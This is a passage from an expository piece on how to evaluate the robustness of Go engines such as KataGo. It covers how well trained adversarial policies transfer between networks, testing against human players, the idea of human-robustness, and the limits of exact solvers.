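Testing a new engine against existing adversaries takes much less compute than training a new one. The ninth adversary from the iterated training had never played KataGo's December 2023 network, which had been trained separately against rings, but it still won 66% of games against that network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. This is zero-shot transfer between two separately defended networks. Other adversaries transferred badly. The gift attack won no games against the 2022 network or the transformer engine, even when those engines used only four visits. A new engine that loses to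 any of these adversaries has a serious flaw, but an engine that beats them all may still be vulnerable to a new attack.

### Human opponents

People can no longer measure the strongest engines in even games because they would lose nearly all of them. Handicap games still give a usable scale, and people can choose openings or plans that no engine would try. Games against people are expensive and few, so they are better for finding particular weaknesses than for producing precise ratings.

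People can also help assess an engine without playing whole games. Tseng and colleagues call an engine human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could never reliably do much better by taking over some of its decisions. An observer who knows how the game ends chooses when the person takes over, but the person does not know the ending. KataGo fails this test in cyclic games because an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring in time. The test does not require a player of KataGo's strength, and it targets the mistakes that a rating is most likely to hide.

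### Exact solvers

Only exact solvers directly measure how close an engine's play is to perfect. In chess, precomputed tables for positions with up to seven pieces can check an engine's endgame moves without relying on another engine's evaluation. The tables don't cover the middlegame, when most of the pieces are still on the board.

Go has been fully solved only on very small boards. David Wu considers 8×8 Go "tentatively (non-rigorously) solved", meaning that KataGo lists most of the best opening lines correctly even if less important ones remain uncertain. That analysis came from KataGo itself, so it is not an independent check on the engine.

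Tests on small boards also miss the known weaknesses. The adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained win with their characteristic attacks only on boards of 11×11 or larger. They win some games on 7×7 and 8×8 boards, but by ordinary play as Black. The komi on those boards favours Black so much that KataGo wins every game as Black against itself. An engine could therefore play perfectly on every board size that anyone has solved and still lose ring-shaped groups on a full-size board.

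Solvers can be more useful on single positions from large boards. If the rest of the board is settled and only a few empty points affect whether a ring survives, a solver can examine every sequence of moves and prove whether it does. A collection of such positions, with some rings that live and some that die, would test any engine's judgement without using another engine as the standard. It would not show whether an opponent could reach those positions in a real game.
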